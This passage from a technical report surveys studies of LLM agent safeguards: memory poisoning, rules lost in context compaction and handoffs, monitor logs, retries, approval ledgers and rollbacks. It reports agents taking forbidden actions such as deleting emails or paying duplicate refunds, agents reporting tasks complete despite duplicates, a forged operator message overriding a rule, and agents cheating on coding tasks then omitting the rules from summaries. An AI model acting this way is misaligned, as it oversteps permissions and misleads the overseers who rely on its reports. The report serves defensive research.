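Their remedy is to save such a label with each note. A model identifies the message that supports the note, and a fixed table converts the sender's role into a label. In a test that ran from conversation to action, this reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) to none, while successful authorised tasks went from 139 to 140. However, the cases come from only 50 conversations, and treating each conversation as one independent observation gives a 95% upper limit of about 7% for the rate of unauthorised actions. The labels also can't restore claims that consolidation left out, which is one reason authorised tasks succeeded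 only 40% of the time.

The shop would have to change Zhan and colleagues' table, which gives everything from a tool the lowest authority, because the shop's approvals come from a tool. Their framework allows separate labels for trusted tools, so the approval service could have its own. The monitor could then accept Monday's note for R1 if the note carries that label and concerns the same order. Enforcing this check outside the model would be safer, since GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when it received the claim with a correct label.

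### How often this happens in use

In all these tests, the researchers supply the planted text or the unauthorised claim. The results therefore estimate how often an attempt succeeds, not how often agents meet one. The frequency of harm in use depends on both:

share of sessions harmed = share of sessions that meet an attempt × success rate per attempt.

With the 41.9% from Xie and colleagues, one attempt in every 100,000 sessions would mean about 4 harmed sessions per million, and one in every 1,000 would mean about 419. The experiments don't show which attempt rate is more realistic. Pulipaka and colleagues cite industry reports of attacks on assistants' memory in realistic settings, so the attempt rate isn't zero, but such reports don't give a rate.

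The success rate may also be different in ordinary use. Test designers choose a second task in which the stored information matters. Zhan and colleagues, for instance, leave the needed value out of the later request so that the agent must get it from memory. In real work, most later tasks may have nothing to do with the stored note. But a note can stay in memory for months and affect many sessions, and attackers can adapt. When Yang and colleagues refined the planted text for each memory system, success rose by about 2% to 31%.

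Authority collapse can happen without an attacker, so its frequency depends on how often an agent stores other people's claims and later acts on them. An organization could estimate that frequency from its own logs if they record what each session wrote to memory and what later sessions read from it.

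## Experiments: which rules are lost in summaries and handoffs

An agent can break a rule because the rule has disappeared from the text its model reads, even when the trace has no gap. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, and added "don't act until I tell you to". In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing while it still had its full history. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent then deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

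The user's instruction has the same form as R1 (no refund before approval):

(¬delete U permission) ∨ G ¬delete.

A monitor that has this formula and reads the harness's log still gives the right verdict after compaction, because compaction shortens the agent's context but removes nothing from the log. Compaction makes the agent more likely to break the rule, and the monitor reports the violation if that happens.

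But the monitor needs each rule as a formula. The shop wrote R1, R2 and R3 down outside any conversation. An instruction typed into a chat becomes a formula only if someone translates it, and until then the rule has an effect only through the agent's context. The monitor also has to label events correctly. If it counted the message to continue as permission, it would miss all 30 violations.

### When the summary omits the rule

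In the inbox test, the summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of them. It deleted emails in 28 of the other 75 sessions (37%). *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found nearly the same rate with a different method. An agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, works through a series of harmless tasks, and then gets a request that would break the rule. A program checks the last tool call for the prohibited effect. Chen ran nine such tasks three times each with seven models, so each row of the table covers 189 episodes.

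| What the agent's context contains | Episodes with a prohibited action |
|---|---|
| Full history, including the rule | 0% |
| Summary of that history | 30% |
| History without any rule | 47% |
| Summary, plus a pinned copy of the rule | 0% |

Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary still contained it, and in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing. These counts come from five of the models and include tests that used planted text to try to make the summary omit the rule. Chen also tested the cause directly with GLM-5.1. Putting the rule back into a summary that lacked it reduced violations from 60% of runs to 0%.

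The loss mattered most for rules specific to one organisation. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms such as not deleting a production database, which models often follow without being told. The shop's rules are also organisation-specific. A second refund looks like ordinary customer service to an agent that doesn't know about R3 (at most one refund).

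The model that writes the summary seems to matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs after its own summaries and in 53% after summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of runs after its own summaries and in 13% after GLM's. A developer who tests only the acting model could miss the problem. The 30% in the table applies to aggressive compaction, because Chen used tight word limits. Violations fell from 28% to 7% as the limit rose from 15 words to 300.

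In these tests a model decided what to leave out. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, fixed the contents of the summary themselves. Five models worked on simulated tasks in four areas, with 100 runs for each kind of context. Agents took an unauthorised action in 0% of runs with the full history, 0% with a summary that kept the constraints, and 87% with a summary that omitted them. **Shortening the history did no harm as long as the constraints stayed in.**

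In one task, the agent was supposed to plan the rollback of a failed software release without carrying it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. The summary without these constraints gave the objective as recovering the service and mentioned that a direct rollback was available, and the agent carried out the rollback. When the summary also included the constraints, the same model asked the owner for a decision.

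Ying and colleagues removed the constraints on purpose and chose four areas with high rates, so the 87% doesn't estimate how often compaction causes harm. Across all ten areas in that part of the study the rate was 62%, and in the customer-refund task it was 48%. In the release example, the summary also widened the task from preparing a plan to recovering the service, which may account for part of the effect. But the summary that included the constraints had the same wider objective and led to no violation.

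Another experiment, in six areas, varied whether the agent had a tool for the prohibited action. When the constraints were missing, agents violated them in 55% of runs with such a tool and in none of the 300 runs without one. Keeping the constraints visible to the agent was less reliable in this experiment than removing the tool, since 9% of runs with the tool still ended in a violation. For R3, this suggests that the harness should withdraw the refund tool for an order once the agent has paid the refund, which works whatever the summary contains.

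### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Wang and colleagues found that the summarization methods they tested kept 17% of user constraints on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries kept 81%.

| | Wang and colleagues: 17% | Salle and colleagues: 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | contexts of about 100,000 tokens, many of them joined from separate conversations | 44 real coding sessions |
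| Constraints | 15 that the researchers wrote, one per context, normally in the first message | 269 that users stated themselves and that still applied |
| Typical content | how the agent should act or answer | most often a feature to build |
| Who compacts | mostly open-weight models, plus two methods that write no summary | the models that users ran in Claude Code |
| Counts as kept | a judge model finds the constraint's meaning in the result | a judge model finds the constraint stated or clearly implied |

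The kind of constraint explains part of the gap. In the real sessions, summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about features, the largest group, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent may change. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the prohibitions. Counting only the last two groups would lower the share kept from 81% to about 64%, which closes roughly a quarter of the gap between 81% and 17%.

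Scoring probably explains less, since using a second judge from another model family changed the measured loss in the real sessions only from 19% to 24.5%. The artificial contexts can't be the whole explanation either, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that were already present in real software tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Much of the remaining gap between the two studies may come from which model does the compacting. Salle and colleagues ran long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. They used the same summary prompt throughout, which explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex. That range is wider than the gap between the two studies, although GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted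 more often, which gave it more chances to lose a rule.

Retention also depended on length. In one set of contexts, it reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the contexts grew. A shop therefore can't assume that either 17% or 81% applies to its own assistant. R1 and R3 limit what the agent may do, and summaries lose rules of that kind more often. The shop would have to test both rules with its own summarising model and typical session length.

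### Repeated compaction

A long session may go through many compactions, each working from the previous summary. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, tested this on 20 real instruction files for agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Code's compaction command. Each round aimed to halve the length. After one round 53% of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds 10%. Rules that survived the first round had a better chance in later ones, since only about 4% would have remained if every round had kept 53%. The later rounds kept about 66% on average, which is still far too low for a rule that has to hold for a whole order.

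In the programming tasks, summaries also lost more rules over longer runs. They lacked an average of 0.9 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. Part of this increase comes from the mix of models, because the models that compact most often produce most of the later summaries. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds of compaction.

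A rule's absence from a summary doesn't always explain a later violation. Salle and colleagues found that agents that cheated on the programming tasks began cheating before the first compaction. They suggest that the violation may instead cause the omission, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary. An investigator therefore needs to know exactly where each compaction occurred in the log before blaming it for a violation.

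### Keeping rules out of the summary

A later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one lost, but the harness can if it pins the rule, which means storing it outside the history being compacted and reinserting it word for word after every compaction. Pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven of Chen's models and added about 47 tokens each time. It also didn't make agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule and 90% when the rule was only in the full history.

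Other text can still contradict a pinned rule. When Chen added a recent message that impersonated the operator and withdrew the rule, agents broke it in 17% of runs. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rule lowered this to 10%. A gate outside the model avoids this problem, because a forged message can't change the formula that the gate checks.

To identify which sentences to pin, Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message and copies any constraint into a separate list, which the harness appends to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers, the agent's model chose the compliant one 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time with the summary alone, which is close to guessing.

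The list covers only what users say, so it would miss a refund policy that the shop's agent read through a tool. Chen found that compaction affects such rules as well. The list also needs a way to remove an instruction that the user has withdrawn. Even when a rule is in context, the agent may not follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after compaction in the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30.

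Zerhoudi and colleagues go further and classify every line of an agent's stored knowledge. Their method copies rules and procedures unchanged and shortens the rest. It kept 100% of the rules at half the original length and 96% over five rounds of shortening, but these figures count only rules that the classifier recognised. At a tenth of the original length, it kept 80%, because the rules and procedures no longer all fitted.

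Rules phrased as facts are the hardest to recognise. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "never" or "must", but a doctor's assistant has to treat it as a prohibition. A simple classifier recognised 62% of rules in this form. The share rose to 90% when the test was instead whether an action could become unsafe without the sentence. In the shop, an agent can't follow R3 without the sentence "Order 17 has already had a refund", even though it looks like a progress note.

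Sometimes a simpler method is enough. Chen found no violations when the harness kept the oldest part of the conversation, where the rule was. In a medical test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, plain truncation preserved the safety facts about as often as their classifier did (93.5% and 95.5%). But truncating the agents' instruction files to half their length lost half the rules, so truncation is only safe for rules that come first.

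### Handoffs that turn a requirement into a remark

Dividing work between agents can remove rules even when nobody summarises anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues split 200 sets of agent instructions into parts. When they split by length, 93% of the sets had at least one part that was missing a rule that applied to it. Splitting by topic lowered this to 40%. Copying each rule into every part it covers lowered it to zero and used 14.5% more tokens on average.

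A handoff can also mention a requirement and still make it ineffective. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with invented office tasks in three steps:

1. A reviewer with full information finds an unmet requirement, for example that a document may not leave the company without a security approval, which is missing.
2. A model writes a handoff in a style that the experiment prescribes.
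3. An executor, which sees the handoff and the task but not the full policy, chooses an action.

The analysis includes only the 1,296 episodes in which the reviewer had found the requirement, so any later error came from the handoff or the executor. A requirement counts as "deactivated" if the handoff no longer presents it as something that must be settled before the action, either because it is missing or because it has become a caveat. In one example handoff, the missing approval is described as a formality that shouldn't block the deadline.

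The table gives the main results for the five kinds of change they tested.

| Kind of change | What the handoff does | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | passes the requirement on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compression | shortens the text over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression | shortens it but keeps the structured fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Plan assimilation | puts an existing plan first | 65.3% | 29.2% |
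| Plan assimilation | puts a deadline first | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Convergence | presents the action as agreed | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Convergence | repeatedly describes the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Ownership deferral | summarises who is responsible | 34.2% | 30.8% |
| Ownership deferral | leaves the approval to someone later | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | cites a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

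Leaving the approval for someone to handle later led to the most forbidden actions, about twice as many as repeated compression, although compression deactivated more requirements. A likely reason is that a deferred approval gives the next agent a reason to go ahead, while a compressed handoff only leaves out information. In a refund case, the first agent might write that the approval "will be sorted out in the next step", and the next agent might assume that paying the refund is that step.

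The experiment prescribed each handoff style, so these rates show what such handoffs can do, not how often agents write them. The executor's instructions also told it to trust the handoff and treat caveats as non-blocking, which makes forbidden actions more likely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro in reasoning mode did so in 58% of episodes. Repeating the experiment in two common agent frameworks, with eight episodes per condition, gave rates of 63% and 75% for deferred approvals.

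The remedy is to pass the requirement on as structured state. Sun and colleagues use four fields: a "stop" label, the unmet condition, the person who can settle it, and a permitted alternative. They ran 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, twice each. Executors took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs without repair and in none after all four fields had been added. With only the stop label missing, they took it in 7.0% of runs.

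In a related test with fresh handoffs, adding only the stop label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while stating only the unmet condition reduced them to 73.4%. Telling an agent not to proceed was therefore much more effective than telling it that approval was missing. But the researchers filled in these fields from their own correct records, so the test doesn't show that an agent would fill them in correctly.

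Another option is to leave the handoff unchanged and tell the executor to check for authorisation before acting. This reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still deactivated. A monitor would find nothing wrong with most of these traces. If the executor passed the same handoff to a third agent without that instruction, the requirement would be as ineffective as before. Tests of a handoff should therefore examine its text as well as the action that follows.

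### What subagents leave out of their reports

Information can also be lost when a subagent reports back to its parent. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, compared a single agent that searches the web with parent agents that delegate searches and see only the subagent's final answer. The tasks asked for facts such as the publication years of books. When a website refused access to a page, the single agent answered 73% of the affected questions correctly. Parents that had to delegate every search answered 54% correctly, and those that could choose whether to delegate answered 52% correctly.

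Stojanovska and colleagues think lost error messages contribute to this difference. A single agent can see which page failed and try another source, but a parent learns about the failure only if the subagent mentions it. In one case, a subagent couldn't open the World Bank's website and didn't say so, and the parent kept sending requests that ran into the same problem. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the pages that failed differed between the arrangements.

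Some errors began in the parent's request. GPT-5 was asked for the publication year of the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, but it told its subagent to find the year of a song with that title. The subagent correctly answered 2015, which was wrong for the novel. Similarly, if a parent passed on the wrong order number, a subagent that notifies customers could follow its contract and still write to the wrong customer.

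Telling subagents to report failures brought only limited gains. The harness records their tool calls, so it could add any failed call to the report without relying on them. For the shop, the report would then show whether the customer was told or the message bounced, and R2 (every refund is later confirmed) depends on which of these happened.

After a correct answer, parents also immediately delegated the same question again in 6% to 9% of cases. A repeated web search only wastes time and money, but a repeated refund task could break R3. A report with the payment's reference number would give the parent less reason to ask again.

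## Replayed logs and injected faults: what a record must contain

A harness can attach a source to every memory entry and pass on every requirement in a handoff, but this helps a monitor only if the record contains that information. Researchers test records by replaying logs of earlier runs through a monitor, or by causing a known fault and checking whether someone could find it from the record. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that few record formats cover all four of tool calls, memory reads and writes, messages between agents, and changes to outside systems.

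### Five rules on existing logs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed logs from three security benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether planted text can hijack an agent doing a user's task, such as paying a bill. STAC contains 483 attacks built from tool calls that look harmless one at a time. R-Judge contains 571 agent records, each labelled safe or unsafe. They checked the logs against rules written in the language of MonPoly, a monitor for a temporal logic that can also refer to data ("this payee") and elapsed time.

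All five rules have the form of R1 (no refund before approval). They require approval before any action that deletes something, switches off a protection, pays money, sends data out, or operates or configures a system. A rule applies to a tool if the tool's name contains a word such as "delete" or "pay".

| Logs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
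| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge records labelled unsafe | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge records labelled safe | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The rules flagged few of R-Judge's unsafe records because most are harmful in their content, such as bad advice or leaked private information, and a tool's name doesn't reveal that.

The false alarms occur because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo logs contains an approval. The rule "no payment without an earlier approval" therefore flags every payment, and a list of risky words would give the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. A bug in the monitor is an unlikely explanation, since four monitors, one formally verified, flagged the same number of STAC attacks.

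Better logging wouldn't have fixed this for AgentDojo. Its user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody approves anything. The harmless runs do break the rules as written, which suggests the rules don't suit those tasks. STAC's conversations allow for approvals, but a user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483. In τ-bench, the simulated customer gave explicit permission before a change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs.

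If a log contains no approval, either nobody gave one, which violates R1, or nobody recorded it, and the apparent violation is a false alarm. The log looks the same in both cases, so a record must also state which event sources the harness was logging at the time.

None of the logs has timestamps either, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own to test a rule that data may leave the company only within 24 hours of consent. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours.

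More detail in the record helps. One refined rule flags a payment only if the payee hasn't appeared in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, this reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. (There were only 25 harmless runs, but a comparison of 700 runs from many models pointed the same way.) An attacker can exploit such a rule by planting one line that resembles account data, which cleared 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. When the rule accepted only payees returned by a lookup the agent had made, the planted line no longer worked and detection stayed the same. The record must therefore link each result to the call that produced it.

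### The twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event carry twelve fields: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and trust domain. Existing benchmarks supply the tool and the action, and sometimes the object and the recipient.

These fields would be enough to check R1 across the shop's two days. If "object" holds the order number, a checker can collect all events about order 17 from both sessions. The approval identifier on Tuesday's refund can link it to Monday's approval. The fields are less useful at other boundaries.

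| Boundary | Fields that help | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Between sessions | session identifier, object, timestamp | a way to notice that a session's record is lost |
| Through memory | source, trust domain | which entry a session wrote and a later one read |
| Delegation | actor | which call started the subagent |

The record of a memory read could list "memory" as the source, but nothing would connect the read to the write. There is also no field for what a summary left out.

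### Recording every transfer

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds these links by having the harness write a record whenever it moves information between the working context, the session's history, persistent memory and the outside environment, or passes a task to a subagent. The paper distinguishes eight kinds of transfer.

| Transfer | What can go wrong | What the harness records |
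|---|---|---|
| Observation: a tool result or web page enters the context | it contains planted instructions | source, trust label, the call that produced it |
| Context assembly: the harness loads rules and memories | an unsuitable memory gets in, or no control enforces a rule | which rules and memories it loaded, and why it admitted them |
| Compaction | the summary omits a constraint | constraints and identifiers kept and dropped, a pointer to the full text |
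| Memory write | the agent stores unverified content | source, trust label, who wrote it |
| Consolidation of memories | a note loses its source or goes stale | the original entries, an authority label, replaced entries |
| Action | the agent acts without authority | arguments, inputs, approval and number of uses, time |
| Delegation | the subagent gets bad input or too much authority | task, permissions, returned result |
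| Rollback | the harness restores only part of the earlier state | what it restored, and which outside effects remain |

Most records identify content by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. The full text stays in a separate store. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so editing or deleting a record later breaks the chain of hashes. The harness keeps the records where the agent can't modify them.

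Shah and Kathrotia illustrate the records with an invented failure in five steps:

1. An agent reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The harness records the page as an untrusted source.
2. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, and the summary omits one of the user's constraints. The compaction record lists that constraint as dropped.
3. The agent saves content from the page to memory. The memory record links the new entry to the page.
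4. A later session loads the entry and the agent does something the user had forbidden. The action's record lists the entry among its inputs.
5. The harness restores the files to an earlier version, but the server that runs the model keeps data from the abandoned work. The rollback record shows restored files and no fresh server state.

An investigator can follow the links from the forbidden action back to the memory entry, and from there to the web page in the earlier session. But the links show only what the model received, not what influenced it. If the context held twenty other items, the action's record lists those too. Finding the one that mattered requires a further test, such as NeuroTaint's check of whether the agent would have acted the same way without a given item.

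### 240 runs with known faults

To test the records, Shah and Kathrotia built a program that writes them and ran it on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a deliberate fault. There were 20 runs for each of six faults:

- planted instructions with a forged source
- a constraint lost in compaction
- a memory that gained authority in consolidation
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old data on the model's server
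- a subagent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted content

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, exact checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Like the AgentDojo logs, the spans led to false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked unauthorised. The exact checks compare hashes and identifiers without calling a model. The faults they missed were constraints that a summary had lost through paraphrase without dropping any identifier.

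Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields to find out which ones help locate the faulty step.

| Fields removed | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|
| none | 98.3% |
| comparison of constraints before and after a rewrite | 83.3% |
| approvals, their use counts and server identifiers | 65.0% |
| links between inputs and outputs | 48.3% |

Losing the links did the most damage, which fits the invented failure above, where the cause was in a different session from the harm.

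**Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their records were designed to capture.** It is hard to detect that an agent used an approval twice if the log has no use count, so the low scores of the two simpler records were largely built into the test. The result shows that these fields work as intended and that such faults are hard to find without them, but not what share of real failures the records would catch. The comparison also used standard spans, and a developer could add the missing fields to a span, as they themselves suggest.

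Each record takes little time to write and little space to store. The median writing time was 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers and 82 microseconds for the eighth, compaction. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day produce about half a terabyte. These figures leave out the full texts, any screenshots and the checks that need a model. To trace memory entries to their origin, a harness must also keep the conversation behind each entry for as long as the entry exists, which could conflict with a promise to delete customers' data.

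### When the agent tries again

Even a complete record of the agent's actions may not be enough for R3 (at most one refund). If a refund request to the payment service times out, the request may have failed, or the service may have paid and its reply may have been lost.

| At the payment service | In the agent's log | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| The first request fails and the second succeeds | refund (no answer), refund (success) | 1 |
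| Both requests succeed but the first reply gets lost | refund (no answer), refund (success) | 2 |
| The network delivers one request twice | refund (success) | 2 |

The first two logs are identical, but only one of them belongs to a run that broke R3. In the third case, the log contains a single successful refund and the customer still receives two. **A monitor can settle R3 here only with the payment service's own records.**

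Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in such situations. The models worked with simulated services in 25,930 runs, most of them under an instruction to do everything exactly once. After a lost reply, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs because they usually checked first. They caused duplicates in 56% of runs when the first request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so its final message is poor evidence for R3.

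Until a request in progress takes effect, every lookup gives the same answer as if the request had failed, so more careful checking can't distinguish the two cases. An agent that would eventually retry after a real failure will therefore also retry a request still in progress, and Li proves that this causes a duplicate whenever the delay is long enough. Waiting works if the longest possible delay is known and short. With delays of up to two hours, waiting for up to an hour avoided duplicates and completed the task in 84% of runs.

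An idempotency key works better. The agent or harness sends this identifier with a request, and the service carries out the request at most once per key. When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from first attempts sent without a key or from agents that invented a new key for the retry. The harness should therefore create the key itself, record it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry.

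### One approval, several payments

Retries also affect approvals. Some harnesses turn an approval into a single-use token that the agent must present when it pays. If the agent isn't sure whether the payment worked, it may ask again and receive a new token for the same approval. Each token is then used properly and the customer gets two refunds. R1 doesn't forbid this, since one approval covers every later refund. The shop needs a limit for each approval a:

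uses(a) ≤ b(a),

where b(a) is the number of payments that the approval allows, usually one.

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) left agents uncertain about the outcome of a risky action in 10,152 runs. The agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply and 24% after a delegation or restart. These figures don't contradict Li's 0.5%, because Li counted duplicate effects, which a repeated request doesn't necessarily cause. Li's agents could also usually look up what had happened. But a harness that issued a fresh token for each request would have approved every repeated request.

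The solution from Xu and colleagues is a ledger with one entry for each approval. The entry identifies the approved action, the user's confirmation and the number of permitted uses. Each use then passes through three states:

1. It is "issued" when the harness accepts the approval. Asking again returns the same entry.
2. It becomes "prepared" just before the payment. The ledger makes this change in a single step, so two subagents can't both claim the same use, and it fixes the idempotency key.
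3. It becomes "committed" when the payment service returns a receipt with that key.

If the harness crashes after step 2, the entry is still "prepared" and the harness retries with the same key. This gives

payments made ≤ uses prepared ≤ uses issued ≤ b.

The first inequality holds only if the payment service enforces the key. Otherwise, the ledger limits how often the harness starts a payment but can't prevent a retry from paying twice. Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted processes in 12,000 test runs and found no excess payments when the service enforced keys. A version that kept all the approval details on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them also produced no excess payments, so the protection comes from the stored state rather than the kind of token.

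The ledger must treat "refund $60 on order 17" and "return $60.00 for order 17" as the same action. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent requests it failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. The ledger also can't check whether the original approval was sound. When the researchers wrongly labelled tools that change things as read-only, 97% of the security cases ended in an unsafe action.

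### After a rollback

A rollback returns an agent to a saved checkpoint, usually after an error. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, compared what existing systems restore:

- LangGraph, a framework for building agents, restores the state of the workflow, including its messages.
- Hermes, a general-purpose agent, restores project files and the latest turn of the conversation.
- Cline, a coding agent, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.
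- E2B, which runs agents in isolated environments, restores the files and running programs inside one.

None of them restores the outside world, so a refund stays paid. Partial restoration can also combine records and files from different times. For example, if Cline restores the files from before a repair but keeps the later history, the agent may have a note that all tests passed alongside a file that would fail them.

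In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to a checkpoint just before a bank transfer that had already gone through. The agent paid again in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without a rollback. The bank's duplicate check missed the second transfer because the agent generated a new reference number for it. Rolling back to the moment of approval also restored an approval token that the agent had already used. A server that checked only the token's signature accepted it in both attempts, while one that kept a list of used tokens rejected it.

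These results explain why the harness has to store approvals and their use counts outside the prompt. A rollback can erase the record of an approval's use from the transcript but leave the approval there. Compaction can drop either one. Two subagents can each receive a copy of the same approval, and when one uses its copy, the other's doesn't change. The harness therefore needs a single count that none of these operations can reset.

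Whoever keeps the trace must also decide whether it includes rolled-back events. Suppose the agent gets an approval and issues a refund, the harness rolls back to just after the approval, and the agent issues the refund again. The restored transcript contains "approve, refund" and satisfies R3. An append-only log contains "approve, refund, rollback, refund" and correctly shows a violation, because both refunds went out.

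Keeping every event is wrong for some other rules, such as the ban on editing a file after closing it. Consider the log "edit, close, rollback, edit, close". If the rollback restored the file to its open state, the second edit broke no rule, but a monitor that ignores the rollback raises a false alarm. The rollback record should list what the harness restored, so that the monitor can reset its state for the file rule while keeping its count of refunds.

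Discarded work can also influence an agent when it no longer appears in any text. As a model reads, the server computes intermediate values for each token and can store them in the KV cache to avoid processing the same text twice. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested what happens when an application deletes a rejected branch from its transcript but keeps using the old cache. The agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient, and the rejected branch had named a different recipient.

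In 25 of 63 cases, the agent sent the document to the recipient from the rejected branch, although the request didn't contain that recipient's name in any of the 63. This never happened when the server rebuilt the cache from the remaining transcript. Replacing only the name in the cached text with neutral text of the same length also removed all 25 errors, so the deleted name that remained in the cache caused them. The same problem occurred in 25 of 45 cases with LangGraph's rollback function, even though it had restored the messages correctly.

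Two of the seven open-weight models failed in all nine of their cases, and three failed in none. The problem arises only when an application keeps a session's cache and continues from it. Servers that reuse cached values only for text in the new request avoid the problem, and Zhang and Yang leave open whether commercial providers' hidden caches have it. A monitor that reads tool calls would still catch a document going to a forbidden address. But an investigator couldn't explain why it was sent from the logged prompts alone, and would also need a rollback record showing that the server had kept the old cache.

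### From recorded runs to live agents

Replay lets a developer test many rules on the same behaviour without rerunning the agent, and its verdicts on the recorded events are as reliable as the record. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the agent had already broken one of the five rules before the last harmful call. A gate could have intervened then, but the log doesn't show what the agent would have done next. It might have given up, asked the user or found another way to do the same thing.

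Replay is reliable only up to the first point where the live system would have acted differently. In *agent-risk* (2026), telling agents in the prompt about a gate made them abandon more runs than a replay of older logs had predicted, but the effect of an unannounced gate was consistent with the replay. *The Replay Gap* (2026) examined logs in which a different model takes over partway through a task. When the change came early, replay evaluated 92% to 97% of the later decisions against a situation that no longer applied.

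With injected faults, the researcher knows the right answer, which makes it possible to count missed faults. Li's test also used live models, so it measured how they react to a fault. Shah and Kathrotia's controlled runs measured whether a record contains the evidence, and they name live use as work still to be done. Neither kind of test shows how common a fault is, and the overall detection rate depends on that:

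overall detection rate = sum over all faults of (share of failures with that fault × detection rate for that fault).

The exact checks missed 10 of the 120 faulty runs, and in all 10 a constraint had been lost through paraphrase. Only 20 of the faulty runs lost a constraint in compaction, and some of those losses weren't paraphrases, so the checks caught less than half of the paraphrased losses. If paraphrased losses made up half of a company's failures, the checks would miss at least a quarter of all failures instead of 8%.

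A developer can combine recorded and live runs by replaying a log up to the point where a new gate would intervene, then letting a live agent continue. This requires the replayed commands to have the same results as before. In *The Replay Gap*, 99.99% of 11,702 commands returned the same status code. The shop would have to use a simulated payment service, since replaying Monday's session against the real one would pay the refund again.
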